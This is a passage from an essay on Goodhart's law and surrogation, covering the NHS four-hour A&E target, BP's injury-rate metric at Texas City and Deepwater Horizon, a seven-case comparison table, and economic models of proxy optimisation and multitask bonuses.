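Stafford Hospital is the best-known example of harm associated with the limit. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, and reported in 2010 and 2013. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at the hospital lay in soiled sheets, went without help to eat and could not reach their water. In A&E, untrained staff decided how urgently patients needed treatment.

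The four-hour limit contributed to the problems in A&E. In 2009 the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, found that doctors had left seriously ill patients in order to treat minor cases that were about to exceed the limit. Francis heard that nurses feared losing their jobs over missed targets and that some had falsified waiting times. The nursing regulator later struck off two A&E sisters for doing so.

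In his 2013 report, Francis blamed the wider failure partly on a board that had given acceptable care a lower priority than national access targets, financial balance and its bid for foundation trust status, which brings more independence from government. The trust had cut more than 150 posts to save £10 million in 2006–07. Francis also criticised weak nursing leadership, a culture that tolerated poor standards, and outside bodies that each assumed another was responsible for acting.

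Much of the worst neglect took place on wards, where the four-hour clock had already stopped. Too few nurses and a board that ignored complaints explain it better than the A&E target does. Francis warned that the mortality statistics could not support any count of needless deaths, including the 400 to 1,200 that newspapers often reported. Stafford therefore provides no usable death toll to subtract from the estimated lives saved. It does show how dangerous the limit could be in a short-staffed hospital whose managers punished missed targets.

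### The target today

The 95% standard remains in force, but the NHS last met it over a full year in 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). In 2025–26 the NHS achieved 74.9%, up from a low of 70.8% three years earlier. NHS England, which oversees the service, has set easier interim targets. The target for March 2026 was 78%, and the NHS reached 77.1%. The target for 2028–29 is an average of 85% over the year. An annual average is a better target because a target for March alone encourages the old tactic of making a special effort only while performance is being measured.

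The overall figure also combines very different results, since major departments met the limit for only 60.9% of visits, against about 96% or more at specialist and minor-injury units. Visits to minor-injury units have grown by half since 2011–12, much faster than visits to major departments. With the 2011–12 mix of visits, today's overall figure would be about 73.4%. If the other units perform as they do now, major departments will need to reach about 77% for the NHS to meet its 85% target.

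Wyatt attributes most of the decline up to 2018 to sicker patients, fuller wards, more testing, and staff and space that did not keep pace. Changes in practice alone added about five million tests a year, possibly because doctors used them to avoid admitting people to crowded wards. If so, some departments were keeping patients in A&E longer to avoid using a ward bed, which is the opposite of a placeholder admission.

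The longest waits have increased most. About 10% of visits to major and specialist departments now last 12 hours or more, up from about 3% before the pandemic. The National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 visits in 2025 lasted over 24 hours, though hospitals' data on these waits are unvalidated. According to the Office for National Statistics, patients who wait at least 12 hours have twice the risk of dying within 30 days of leaving as patients who wait two hours. Differences in how ill the patients were may explain part of this.

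The four-hour measure gives hospitals no reason to shorten these waits, because a 24-hour stay counts the same as one of four hours and a minute. According to The King's Fund, a health think tank, NHS England once proposed using the average time in A&E as the main measure instead. Every extra hour would then count. The government kept the four-hour standard, but in 2025 NHS England added what amounts to a paired measure, a target that no more than 10% of visits last 12 hours or longer. The NHS met that target in 2025–26, even though the share of such visits was about three times what it had been before the pandemic.

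## BP and the injury rate as a measure of plant safety

The recordable injury rate is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. BP relied on it to judge safety at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. None of the investigations of the explosion found that BP had falsified its injury rate, whereas some English hospitals met the four-hour limit by recording false times. An accurate rate could still mislead BP's managers, because the refinery was getting better at preventing everyday injuries while its equipment decayed.

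### What the rate counts

An injury is recordable if it leads to time off work, lighter duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the formula:

Rate = injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Suppose 2,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year at a refinery, for a total of 4 million hours, and 20 of them have a recordable injury that year. The rate is 20 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1.0.

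The official rate leaves out deaths. BP included them but counted each death as one injury. Under BP's method, an explosion that killed 15 people at this imaginary refinery would raise the rate from 1.0 to 1.75, the same increase as 15 sprained wrists that needed a doctor.

The injury rate is a reasonable measure of common injuries, because they happen often enough for a manager to notice a trend and the shared formula allows comparison between plants. But safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. The two kinds of accident have different causes. A worker may fall because a handrail is missing, whereas a refinery may explode because a pipe has corroded or a gauge has failed. Fitting handrails lowers the injury rate but does not repair the pipe,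 which makes this a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. A dangerous plant can also run for years without exploding, so its injury rate in a typical year does not reflect the risk of an explosion.

### Texas City before the explosion

The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel's 2007 report examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries.

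In March 2004, a furnace pipe burst at Texas City and caused a $30 million fire. A contractor died in a fall in May. In July, managers at the refinery told the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business that their injury rate was the "best ever". In September, hot water and steam killed two more workers. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever".

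BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is the strongest evidence that the measure did harm, since it links the falling rate to a specific decision.

The bonus scheme weighted cost control at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003–04 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. A manager who postponed a pipe inspection could therefore improve the cost score without hurting the safety score. BP raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004.

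The Texas City refinery had been short of maintenance money since before BP owned it. Under Amoco, which merged with BP in 1999, annual maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by about 25%. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City made nearly all of it. Maintenance spending there rose by a third in 2003–04, although much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. BP then asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget, and Texas City's manager got less than half of it reversed.

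The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded from this history that cost-cutting had damaged process safety. The Baker panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources, but said it lacked the evidence to decide whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to cut costs. Under its terms of reference, the panel was not to assign blame, so the Board's account is the better guide to what happened at Texas City.

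Managers at the refinery and in London received many warnings:

- A 2002 study found more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". It rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent.
- A 2003 audit described the condition of the refinery's infrastructure and equipment as poor.
- In a survey completed in January 2005, consultants found an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the staff. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a major accident.
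- A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

The refinery also counted its leaks, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's managers therefore had evidence of the danger, but they based bonuses on the injury rate. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. This was surrogation, and it began with a design error, because the injury rate had never been a good measure of explosion risk.

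### The day of the explosion

On the morning of 23 March, after a month of maintenance, operators restarted a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

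The liquid spilled over into a pipe at the top of the tower and ran down to three safety valves near the ground. Its weight forced the valves open for six minutes, and it flowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the chimney, fell and formed a cloud of vapour. An idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the cloud at 1:20 p.m.

All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. The authorities ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

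BP's own investigation stressed that its staff had failed to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Staff had failed to follow them, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, that the refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, and that managers knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty. An operator's mistake also doesn't explain the trailers or the open chimney. In 2002 engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but BP chose a cheaper option.

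There had also been earlier warning signs at the same unit that did not affect the injury rate. In more than three quarters of its restarts over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. The chimney had released flammable material eight times, and the refinery had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, fined BP $21 million for 301 violations. But OSHA had made the same mistake as BP by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so it gave less attention to plants where disasters were rare but possible.

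### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Managers from BP and Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

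In July 2010, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, emailed employees that injuries and deaths had been falling before the Macondo blowout, which he called "a terrible exception to that trend". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes the email as an example of the old error of judging plant safety by injury rates. The Board found that BP and Transocean still measured and rewarded personal safety while giving process safety less attention.

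An earlier incident on the rig would have been more informative. On 8 March the crew responded slowly to a "kick", a surge of oil or gas into the well that can turn into a blowout. BP's rules required an entry in its incident database, but nobody made one. Transocean wrote a brief report that proposed no corrective action. The crew's response time to kicks would have been a useful measure, though nobody can know whether tracking it would have prevented the disaster.

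Transocean nonetheless told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance", as Barr reported in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011). After the SEC questioned the claim, Transocean (2011) explained how it had worked out its executives' bonuses. Safety counted for a quarter of the total, split equally between two measures:

| Measure | Target | Result in 2010 | Payment under the formula, as a share of target |
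|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% |
| Potential severity of incidents | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% |

Each death counted as one case in the injury rate. Transocean had designed the second measure to give more weight to serious incidents, but a death scored 30 points and an injury that needed only medical treatment scored 3. The scale had no higher score for an event that could kill an entire crew. Under the two measures together, executives would have received 115% of their target pay for safety in a year when an explosion killed 11 people.

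The directors responsible for pay overrode the formula and paid nothing for the injury rate. They kept the severity payment, so executives received 67.4% of their safety target. The previous year, after deaths in four regions, the directors had cancelled the whole bonus. The chief executive's total bonus for 2010 was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). After widespread criticism, senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

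### Whether a low injury rate means anything

Some managers would defend the injury rate as a sign of how well a company is run, because the same people often supervise ladders and pressure valves, and poor training or exhausted crews can cause accidents with either. OSHA (2016) calls studying injury data a "vital component" of finding hazards, though only one of several. It also warns that a single case can distort the rate at a small workplace. At a firm with ten full-time workers, one injury in a year produces a rate of 10 per 100 full-time workers.

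A high injury rate can suggest that a plant is unsafe, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is safe. A company that cannot prevent falls may well neglect its valves too, but a company can also reduce injuries with gloves, handrails and reminders that do nothing for the valves. The Baker panel found that BP had a "relatively effective" system for personal safety but serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries.

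The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists other plants that had good injury records before major accidents. A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions killed 23 people in 1989. In 2010, the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award based on injury records a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven. These cases show that a plant with a low injury rate can still have a major accident, but they cannot establish that the rate is worthless as a measure of that risk, because the Board chose plants that had accidents. Testing the measure would require comparing how often plants with high and low injury rates have major accidents.

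### Separate indicators for process safety

The Baker panel recommended that BP and the industry develop separate lagging and leading indicators of process safety. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks. A leading indicator, such as the share of equipment inspections done on time, shows whether precautions are working.

The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published such a set for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Its Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754) has four tiers:

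1. Releases of material with serious consequences, such as a death or a costly fire, or above a set quantity.
2. Smaller releases with lesser consequences.
3. Near misses, such as a tower filled beyond its safe limit.
4. Signs of how well the plant maintains its precautions, such as overdue inspections and repairs.

At Texas City, the repeated overfilling of the tower would have appeared in Tier 3 and the neglected repairs in Tier 4. Leaks at a refinery are also more closely related to explosions than minor injuries such as sprained wrists are, because a major fire usually begins with a release of flammable material.

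That makes these indicators more relevant than the injury rate, but the evidence that they predict major accidents comes mostly from hindsight. Leaks at Texas City rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, but other plants may have had similar increases without a disaster. Better reporting can also raise the count when the danger hasn't increased. Major accidents are too rare for a single refinery to test its indicators against them. At a 2012 hearing, the Board's investigators claimed only that good indicators "might have revealed" many of the failings behind the Deepwater Horizon explosion (Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012)).

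Process safety indicators can become targets too. The Texas City refinery tracked the share of process safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an incident, that staff completed on time. This share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, after the refinery removed it from its bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have led staff to repair dangerous equipment. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that staff at the refinery habitually ticked off safety steps they had not carried out, so some of the tasks counted in the 95% may never have been done.

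## The seven cases in one table

| Case | Real goal | Measure or target | Why it once seemed sound | Pressure applied | How it detached | How it came to light | Main consequence | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots able to fly the new model safely | Level B training, with no simulator | The level reflects how far two models differ | At least $1 million off each Southwest aircraft | Boeing played down MCAS | Two crashes and the inquiries after them | 346 deaths | Simulator training for all MAX pilots |
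| Volkswagen | Clean air where people drive | NOx over a fixed laboratory cycle | Repeatable, and equal for all carmakers | No sales without a pass | Software ran full controls only in tests | Road tests by a university | An estimated 1,200 early deaths in Europe from cars sold in Germany | A road test beside the laboratory one |
| Theranos | Accurate results from a few drops of blood | Proficiency-test scores | An outside body supplies and grades the samples | Permission to test patients | Staff reportedly ran the samples on better machines | Press investigation, inspectors, former staff | Two years of Edison results void | Nothing; the laboratory lost its certificate |
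| Wells Fargo | Lasting, useful customer relationships | Products per household | Customers who choose many products tend to stay | Daily rankings and fear of dismissal | Staff opened unwanted and unauthorised accounts | Press reports and a city's lawsuit | Up to 3.5 million suspect accounts | Bonuses for customer service |
| Length of stay | Recovery without needless hospital care | Average days per patient | People who recover faster leave sooner | A fixed payment per diagnosis | Some patients left before they were stable | Researchers' study of medical records | 22% rise in the share of unstable discharges | Nothing; a readmission penalty joined it |
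| Four-hour limit | Prompt and safe emergency care | Share of patients who leave A&E within four hours | Delay is dangerous and easy to time | Fines, public ratings, managers' jobs | False times, ambulance queues, placeholder admissions | Surveys, inquiries and a spike in departures | An estimated 14% fewer deaths, despite the gaming | Nothing; a 12-hour limit joined it |
| BP | A plant that does not explode | Recordable injury rate | Injuries are frequent enough to show a trend | Managers' bonuses | Injuries fell while equipment decayed | An explosion and its investigations | 15 deaths at Texas City | Process safety indicators beside it |

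Only Wells Fargo dropped its measure entirely. Regulators still grade pilot training by level, test cars on rollers, and send laboratories samples of known content. Hospitals and refineries still report the old figures, usually alongside a second one.

### Which variants fit

Manheim and Garrabrant note that their four variants often occur together, and most of these cases need more than one label.

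- Boeing: causal and adversarial. The training level stayed low because of what Boeing told the FAA, while the demands on pilots grew. The fit is only fair, because the level was an official's ruling and not a reading from an instrument.
- Volkswagen: causal and adversarial. The software lowered NOx in the test and left it high on the road. No other case fits as well.
- Theranos: causal for the proficiency tests, and regressional for quality control, where staff could keep whichever device happened to pass. The lies to investors fit none of the variants.
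- Wells Fargo: causal and adversarial. Empty accounts raised the ratio without making any customer more loyal. The extremal label fits loosely, since households were running out of products they wanted, but the ratio itself rose only slowly.
- Length of stay: extremal. Cutting a ten-day stay appears mostly harmless and cutting a five-day stay appears risky, though the evidence of harm is moderate. The case managers who ended rehabilitation on a predicted day belong under causal.
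- Four-hour limit: causal and adversarial where staff recorded false times or relabelled trolleys as beds. None of the labels applies to the patients whom staff treated faster.
- BP: causal, but a poor fit, since nobody had shown that the injury rate ever tracked the risk of an explosion.

BP is hard to fit to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes a statistical relationship collapse, because at BP there may have been little relationship to collapse. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) offer terms that fit better in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a comparison of failing measures in biology, economics and government. They call a failure "closed" when pursuing a measure makes the measure worse, and "open" when the measure was poor for other reasons. They say relying more on the measure may help in an open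 failure and tends to do harm in a closed one. BP is mainly an open failure, but relying more on the measure would not have helped. A larger bonus for low injury rates would have prevented more sprains but given managers even less reason to spend money on pipes.

"Adversarial" also covers two situations that need separate treatment. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, someone who already has other aims acts knowing how a regulator will judge the result. Volkswagen, for example, wanted to sell diesels whether or not a test existed. In a "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on snakes in colonial India, the reward itself creates the motive. Wells Fargo's bankers did not want to open empty accounts until the bank began to count them. Ending the sales goals therefore removed most of the bankers' motive, whereas a carmaker would still profit from cheap pollution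 controls under any test.

The regressional variant hardly appears in these cases, although its mathematics is the best understood. It arises when someone chooses among candidates by their scores, whereas most of the people in these cases were trying to raise a score. Wells Fargo came close to it when it had the leader of its top-ranked region teach the others. By choosing a leader from the top of the ranking, the bank also selected for whatever else had raised that region's position.

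### False figures, changed conduct and irrelevant facts

Some of the figures were false. Nurses at Stafford invented departure times, and Theranos staff deleted readings so that a quality-control run would pass.

More often the figure was accurate, but people had changed what they did to produce it. Volkswagen's cars did emit little NOx in laboratory tests. The accounts Wells Fargo counted did exist, including those no customer had asked for, and the patients hospitals sent home early had in fact left. Boeing is harder to place because the FAA's ruling was genuine, but the officials who made it lacked information that would have mattered.

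BP's injury rate was a true answer to a question about sprains and falls, but managers used it to answer a question about explosions.

An auditor who checked only whether the figures were recorded accurately would have caught the false departure times but passed Volkswagen's test results, Wells Fargo's ratio and BP's injury log. Accurate records are therefore weak evidence that a measure still reflects the real goal.

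The amount of harm depends more on whether a measure covers part of what people value or is merely correlated with it, a distinction Neth draws in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*). Waiting time is part of good emergency care, and freedom from injury is part of safety, so a real improvement in either helps someone. Nobody values a bank account or a short training course for its own sake. This helps explain how a heavily gamed waiting-time limit could still save lives while 500 empty accounts would benefit no customer.

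### Who chose the measure and who paid for its failure

Public bodies chose the measures for training levels, car emissions, proficiency tests and emergency departments. Wells Fargo and BP chose their own. Length of stay fits neither group, because Medicare set only a price and hospitals worked out that shorter stays would be more profitable. Measures became detached from their goals whether they were set by outside regulators or by the companies themselves, so having an outside regulator was not enough alone to prevent it.

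The people who gamed the measures ranged from engineers and managers at Volkswagen and Boeing to branch staff at Wells Fargo and nurses in A&E. John and colleagues point out that whoever sets a measure for one group may also be judged by one. Some people in these cases were in that position, including Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo, who set measures for the branches and was judged by investors.

The people who improved the measure seldom suffered the main harm, which fell on passengers, people who breathed the exhaust, patients, bank customers and the contractors in BP's trailers. Wells Fargo's staff are a partial exception, since about 5,300 of them lost their jobs. John and colleagues argue that competition limits such failures in business, because a company that relies on misleading indicators for too long will go bankrupt. Of the five companies here, only Theranos closed. Competition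 can punish a company much less reliably when the losses fall on other people than when the company itself loses money.

Detachment lasted much longer in some cases than in others. At Boeing it lasted about three years, from the extension of MCAS in March 2016 to the grounding in March 2019. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Theranos sold unreliable tests for about two years, and Volkswagen sold its diesels for about seven. At Wells Fargo, fourteen years passed between the first known case of a whole branch gaming a sales campaign and the end of the sales goals. In hospitals, detachment was only ever partial and has no clear end. A failure probably ends sooner when everyone can see the harm, as with an air crash that makes the news the same day, than when customers may never notice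 it, as with an empty savings account.

In all five companies, some insiders knew that something was wrong, but they knew different things. Volkswagen's engineers understood the whole scheme because they had built it. Knowledge at Boeing was scattered. Four of the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS, and investigators found no evidence that they told the agency, according to HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures*. Other employees asked about repeated activations and the single sensor, but the House committee found that nobody had looked into such questions thoroughly, according to CBS News. Better reporting might have prevented the MAX crashes. At BP, senior managers already had the warnings they needed but took comfort from the injury rate.

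### What a list of failures cannot show

All seven cases are famous because something went wrong, or was said to have gone wrong, so they cannot show how often measures fail. If 1,000 organisations tied rewards to a measure, there would be at least seven failures to write about whether it failed badly in ten of them or in 600.

This objection is correct, and broader studies give a milder picture. *Do Second Generation Performance Systems in Public Organizations Perform Better* (Gerrish, 2014) pooled 2,188 effects from 49 studies of performance management in public bodies. The average effect on performance was small, but it was substantially larger where the better studies recorded good management practices. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (George and van der Wal) pooled studies of performance pay in public administration and also found a small positive effect. If detachment usually cancelled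 the benefits of measurement, these averages should be around zero or negative.

These averages may include gains from gaming if the studies judged organisations by the same indicators that managers had a reason to inflate. A small average can also hide large gains in some places and serious harm in others.

One of the seven cases, the four-hour limit on A&E waits, has also received a favourable evaluation. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 English hospital trusts and found that waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They looked for the harmful side effects that critics had predicted and found no evidence of them. That is hard to reconcile with the ambulance queues and hallway trolleys that Bevan and Hood documented from the same decade, or with the 12% rise in admissions that Gruber and colleagues later estimated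 for 2011–13. Distortions may have grown as wards filled up, or the earlier data may have been too coarse to reveal them. Kelman and Friedman's result is still a good reason not to assume that a few vivid stories describe a typical hospital.

The theory does not imply that most measures fail, either. John and colleagues hold that rewarding an imperfect measure always creates pressure towards failure, but that the measure diverges from the goal only when nothing counterbalances that pressure. The cases can show how failure happens, but not which of their common features cause it. Insiders gave warnings at Boeing, Wells Fargo and BP, but employees probably also give warnings in organisations that never have a disaster, and nobody has counted those warnings.

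### Fraud and bad engineering under a fashionable name

According to the Department of Justice, Boeing "fraudulently obtained" the FAA's decision on training. Courts convicted Elizabeth Holmes and several Volkswagen managers of fraud. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the inquiry's overall verdict on the MAX, which lists faulty engineering assumptions, secretive managers and weak oversight as causes, but does not mention a measured target. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that lies and mistakes explain these cases, and that Goodhart's law adds nothing to the explanation.

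One way to test this is to imagine each case without the target and ask how much of the failure would remain.

Both the Volkswagen and the bank account frauds depended on a target. Volkswagen would have had no reason to write software that detected laboratory tests if there had been no laboratory limit to meet. Its cars might have polluted just as much, but nobody would have mistaken them for clean ones. Few bankers would have forged signatures to open empty accounts if they had not had sales goals.

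The Boeing case is roughly half a flaw in MCAS that did not depend on the target and half a concealment that largely did. To address the flaw, Boeing made MCAS less powerful and had it use two sensors, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max*. Simulator training addressed what the target had discouraged.

At BP, the budget cuts, the faulty gauge and the trailers would have remained, but executives would not have had the improving figure that persuaded them not to intervene. The sceptic is right about Theranos, except for the proficiency tests, because almost everything that deceived the investors would have remained.

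Even where the target is essential to explaining a case, it does not replace the charge of fraud, which identifies the wrong and the person responsible. The target helps explain why thousands of bankers in different cities committed the same wrong at the same time, which would be hard to attribute to bad character. But it excuses nobody, since some Volkswagen staff faced the same emissions limit and argued against the device.

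### Whether each measure has one true goal behind it

The first column of the table is based on the assumption that each organisation had a real goal that its measure could miss. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a reply to John and colleagues, Fernández-Dols (2024) rejects that assumption, arguing that abstract goals such as justice or safety have no single concrete translation, so it makes no sense to call one translation a success and another a failure. On this account, a measure stays in use because people share the illusion that they are accomplishing the goal. Fernández-Dols sees even the Hanoi rat bounty as part of an impossible attempt to build a French city in the tropics, with sewers that were an ideal habitat for rats, rather than as a bad measure of a sensible aim.

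Wells Fargo's hollow 2013 cross-selling record looks very much like an illusion of accomplishment. John and colleagues accept much of the criticism, agreeing that there is no single correct goal and that a measure fails only relative to somebody's purpose. Level B training, for example, was a success for Boeing's sales staff but a failure for passengers. But they deny that people should stop trying to approximate a goal because it is unattainable.

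Neth's paper gives a more exact answer by working out how little anyone has to assume about the goal. It adapts a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the value of a situation depends on several features and a measure covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Maximizing the measure then drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting an unmeasured feature could be moved to a measured one to raise the measure further.

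Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the value of a situation is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only combinations for which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The total is highest, at 6.64, when happiness and beauty are both about 3.32. Someone who can measure only happiness will push it to about 4.25, which leaves nothing for beauty and a total of 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if both started at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both started at 2. The same crude measure therefore does harm when things are already fairly good and helps a little when they are poor. This may partly explain why the four-hour limit did good in a service where patients had been lying on trolleys for 12 hours.

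A condition that Neth calls Actual Balance separates the two outcomes. It holds when some unmeasured feature is now above its minimum, and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Pursuing the measure far enough will then leave people worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, which requires a numerical scale of value with no lower limit. It can also hold when pursuing the measure improves matters, as it does when both features start at 2. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of situations from better to worse, which can leave some pairs unranked.

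The BP case easily meets that requirement. People can disagree about what safety means and how much it is worth, and still agree that a refinery with no minor injuries but no working gauges is worse than the one BP had. The same goes for an aircraft whose pilots need almost no training but cannot control it. However, Neth's model leaves out strategic behaviour, so it describes BP's neglect of its equipment better than Volkswagen's deception.

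Fernández-Dols's objection holds up better in the hospital cases, because people there dispute the ranking itself. A patient may be glad to go home three days early while the daughter who has to nurse her is not. Doctors who agree that a 12-hour wait is dangerous can still disagree about how many unnecessary admissions to accept in order to shorten it by an hour. The RAND researchers could count unstable discharges, and Gruber and colleagues could estimate lives saved, but people would still have to decide how to weigh such outcomes against each other.

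## What keeps a measure tied to its goal

Neth's model describes what happens when someone maximizes an incomplete measure. In practice, an employer can choose how strongly to reward gains on that measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how large a bonus should be when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them, and found that under some conditions it is best to offer no bonus.

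Before Holmstrom and Milgrom, economists mostly modelled a job as a single task. In those models, a bonus made people work harder but also made their pay depend partly on luck. Bonuses should therefore be common, but many firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained this by adding a second task. A bonus then also affects how people divide their time between tasks, so a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' scores in basic skills has a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

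### A bonus on half the job

A hypothetical plant nursery has one employee, who works ten hours a day. She sells plants, which the till records, and tends them, which is hard to measure. Untended plants die and unsold ones earn nothing, so we assume a day's work is worth £10 times her hours of selling times her hours of tending. On a fixed salary, she prefers to sell for three hours and tend for seven. Her sales are proportional to the time she spends selling, so a commission works like an hourly bonus for selling. For each £2 added to that hourly bonus, she moves one hour from tending to selling.

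| Bonus per hour of selling | Hours selling | Hours tending | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 3 | 7 | £210 |
| £4 | 5 | 5 | £250 |
| £10 | 8 | 2 | £160 |
| £14 | 10 | 0 | £0 |

A small bonus corrects her preference for tending. As the bonus rises above £4, sales keep increasing but the value of her work falls, and at £14 the nursery pays her £140 a day in bonuses for work that is worth nothing. If she had already been dividing her day evenly, any bonus would have done harm.

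Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on the measured task follows the same logic. In simplified notation, it is

Bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + R)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. R grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. For each unit of effort she adds to the measured task, she takes d units away from the unmeasured one. At the nursery d is 1, because the day has a fixed length. When she sells for three hours, extra selling is worth £70 an hour and extra tending only £30, so a bonus helps. When she sells for eight hours, extra selling is worth £20 an hour and extra tending £80, so the owner would do better to discourage selling. If effort on one task makes the other easier, d is negative, and a bonus on the measured task benefits both.

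Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a homeowner who wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to be careful and helpful, which is not. Suppose the job is worth nothing without some care, and the builder will work a reasonable day for a fixed fee, dividing his time as the homeowner asks because he doesn't mind how he spends it. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives him a reason to put every hour into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in this case has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. They thought this explained why home-improvement contracts rarely reward punctuality, while similar clauses are common in commercial building, where buyers can specify and check quality.

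The builder's all-or-nothing response comes from the assumption that he does not care how he spends his time. Someone who takes pride in careful work responds to a bonus more gradually, as the nursery worker does, so a modest bonus can do more good than harm.

Fast-food chains fit the theory. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it. A large sales bonus might tempt an employed manager, who doesn't own that value, to neglect it. The theory can explain this pattern, but franchisees and managers differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't test it.

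An employer can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer can benefit from giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another, with a strong bonus only for the first. The nursery could employ a seller on commission and a gardener on a salary. This works only when the tasks can be separated. A banker who advises customers about accounts is also selling those accounts, which may be why Wells Fargo ended its sales goals instead of moving them to separate staff.

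### Experiments on surrogation

The workers in this model always know what they are neglecting, but real employees may lose sight of it. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) used the name "surrogation" for treating a measure as the strategy itself, and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. People were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several.

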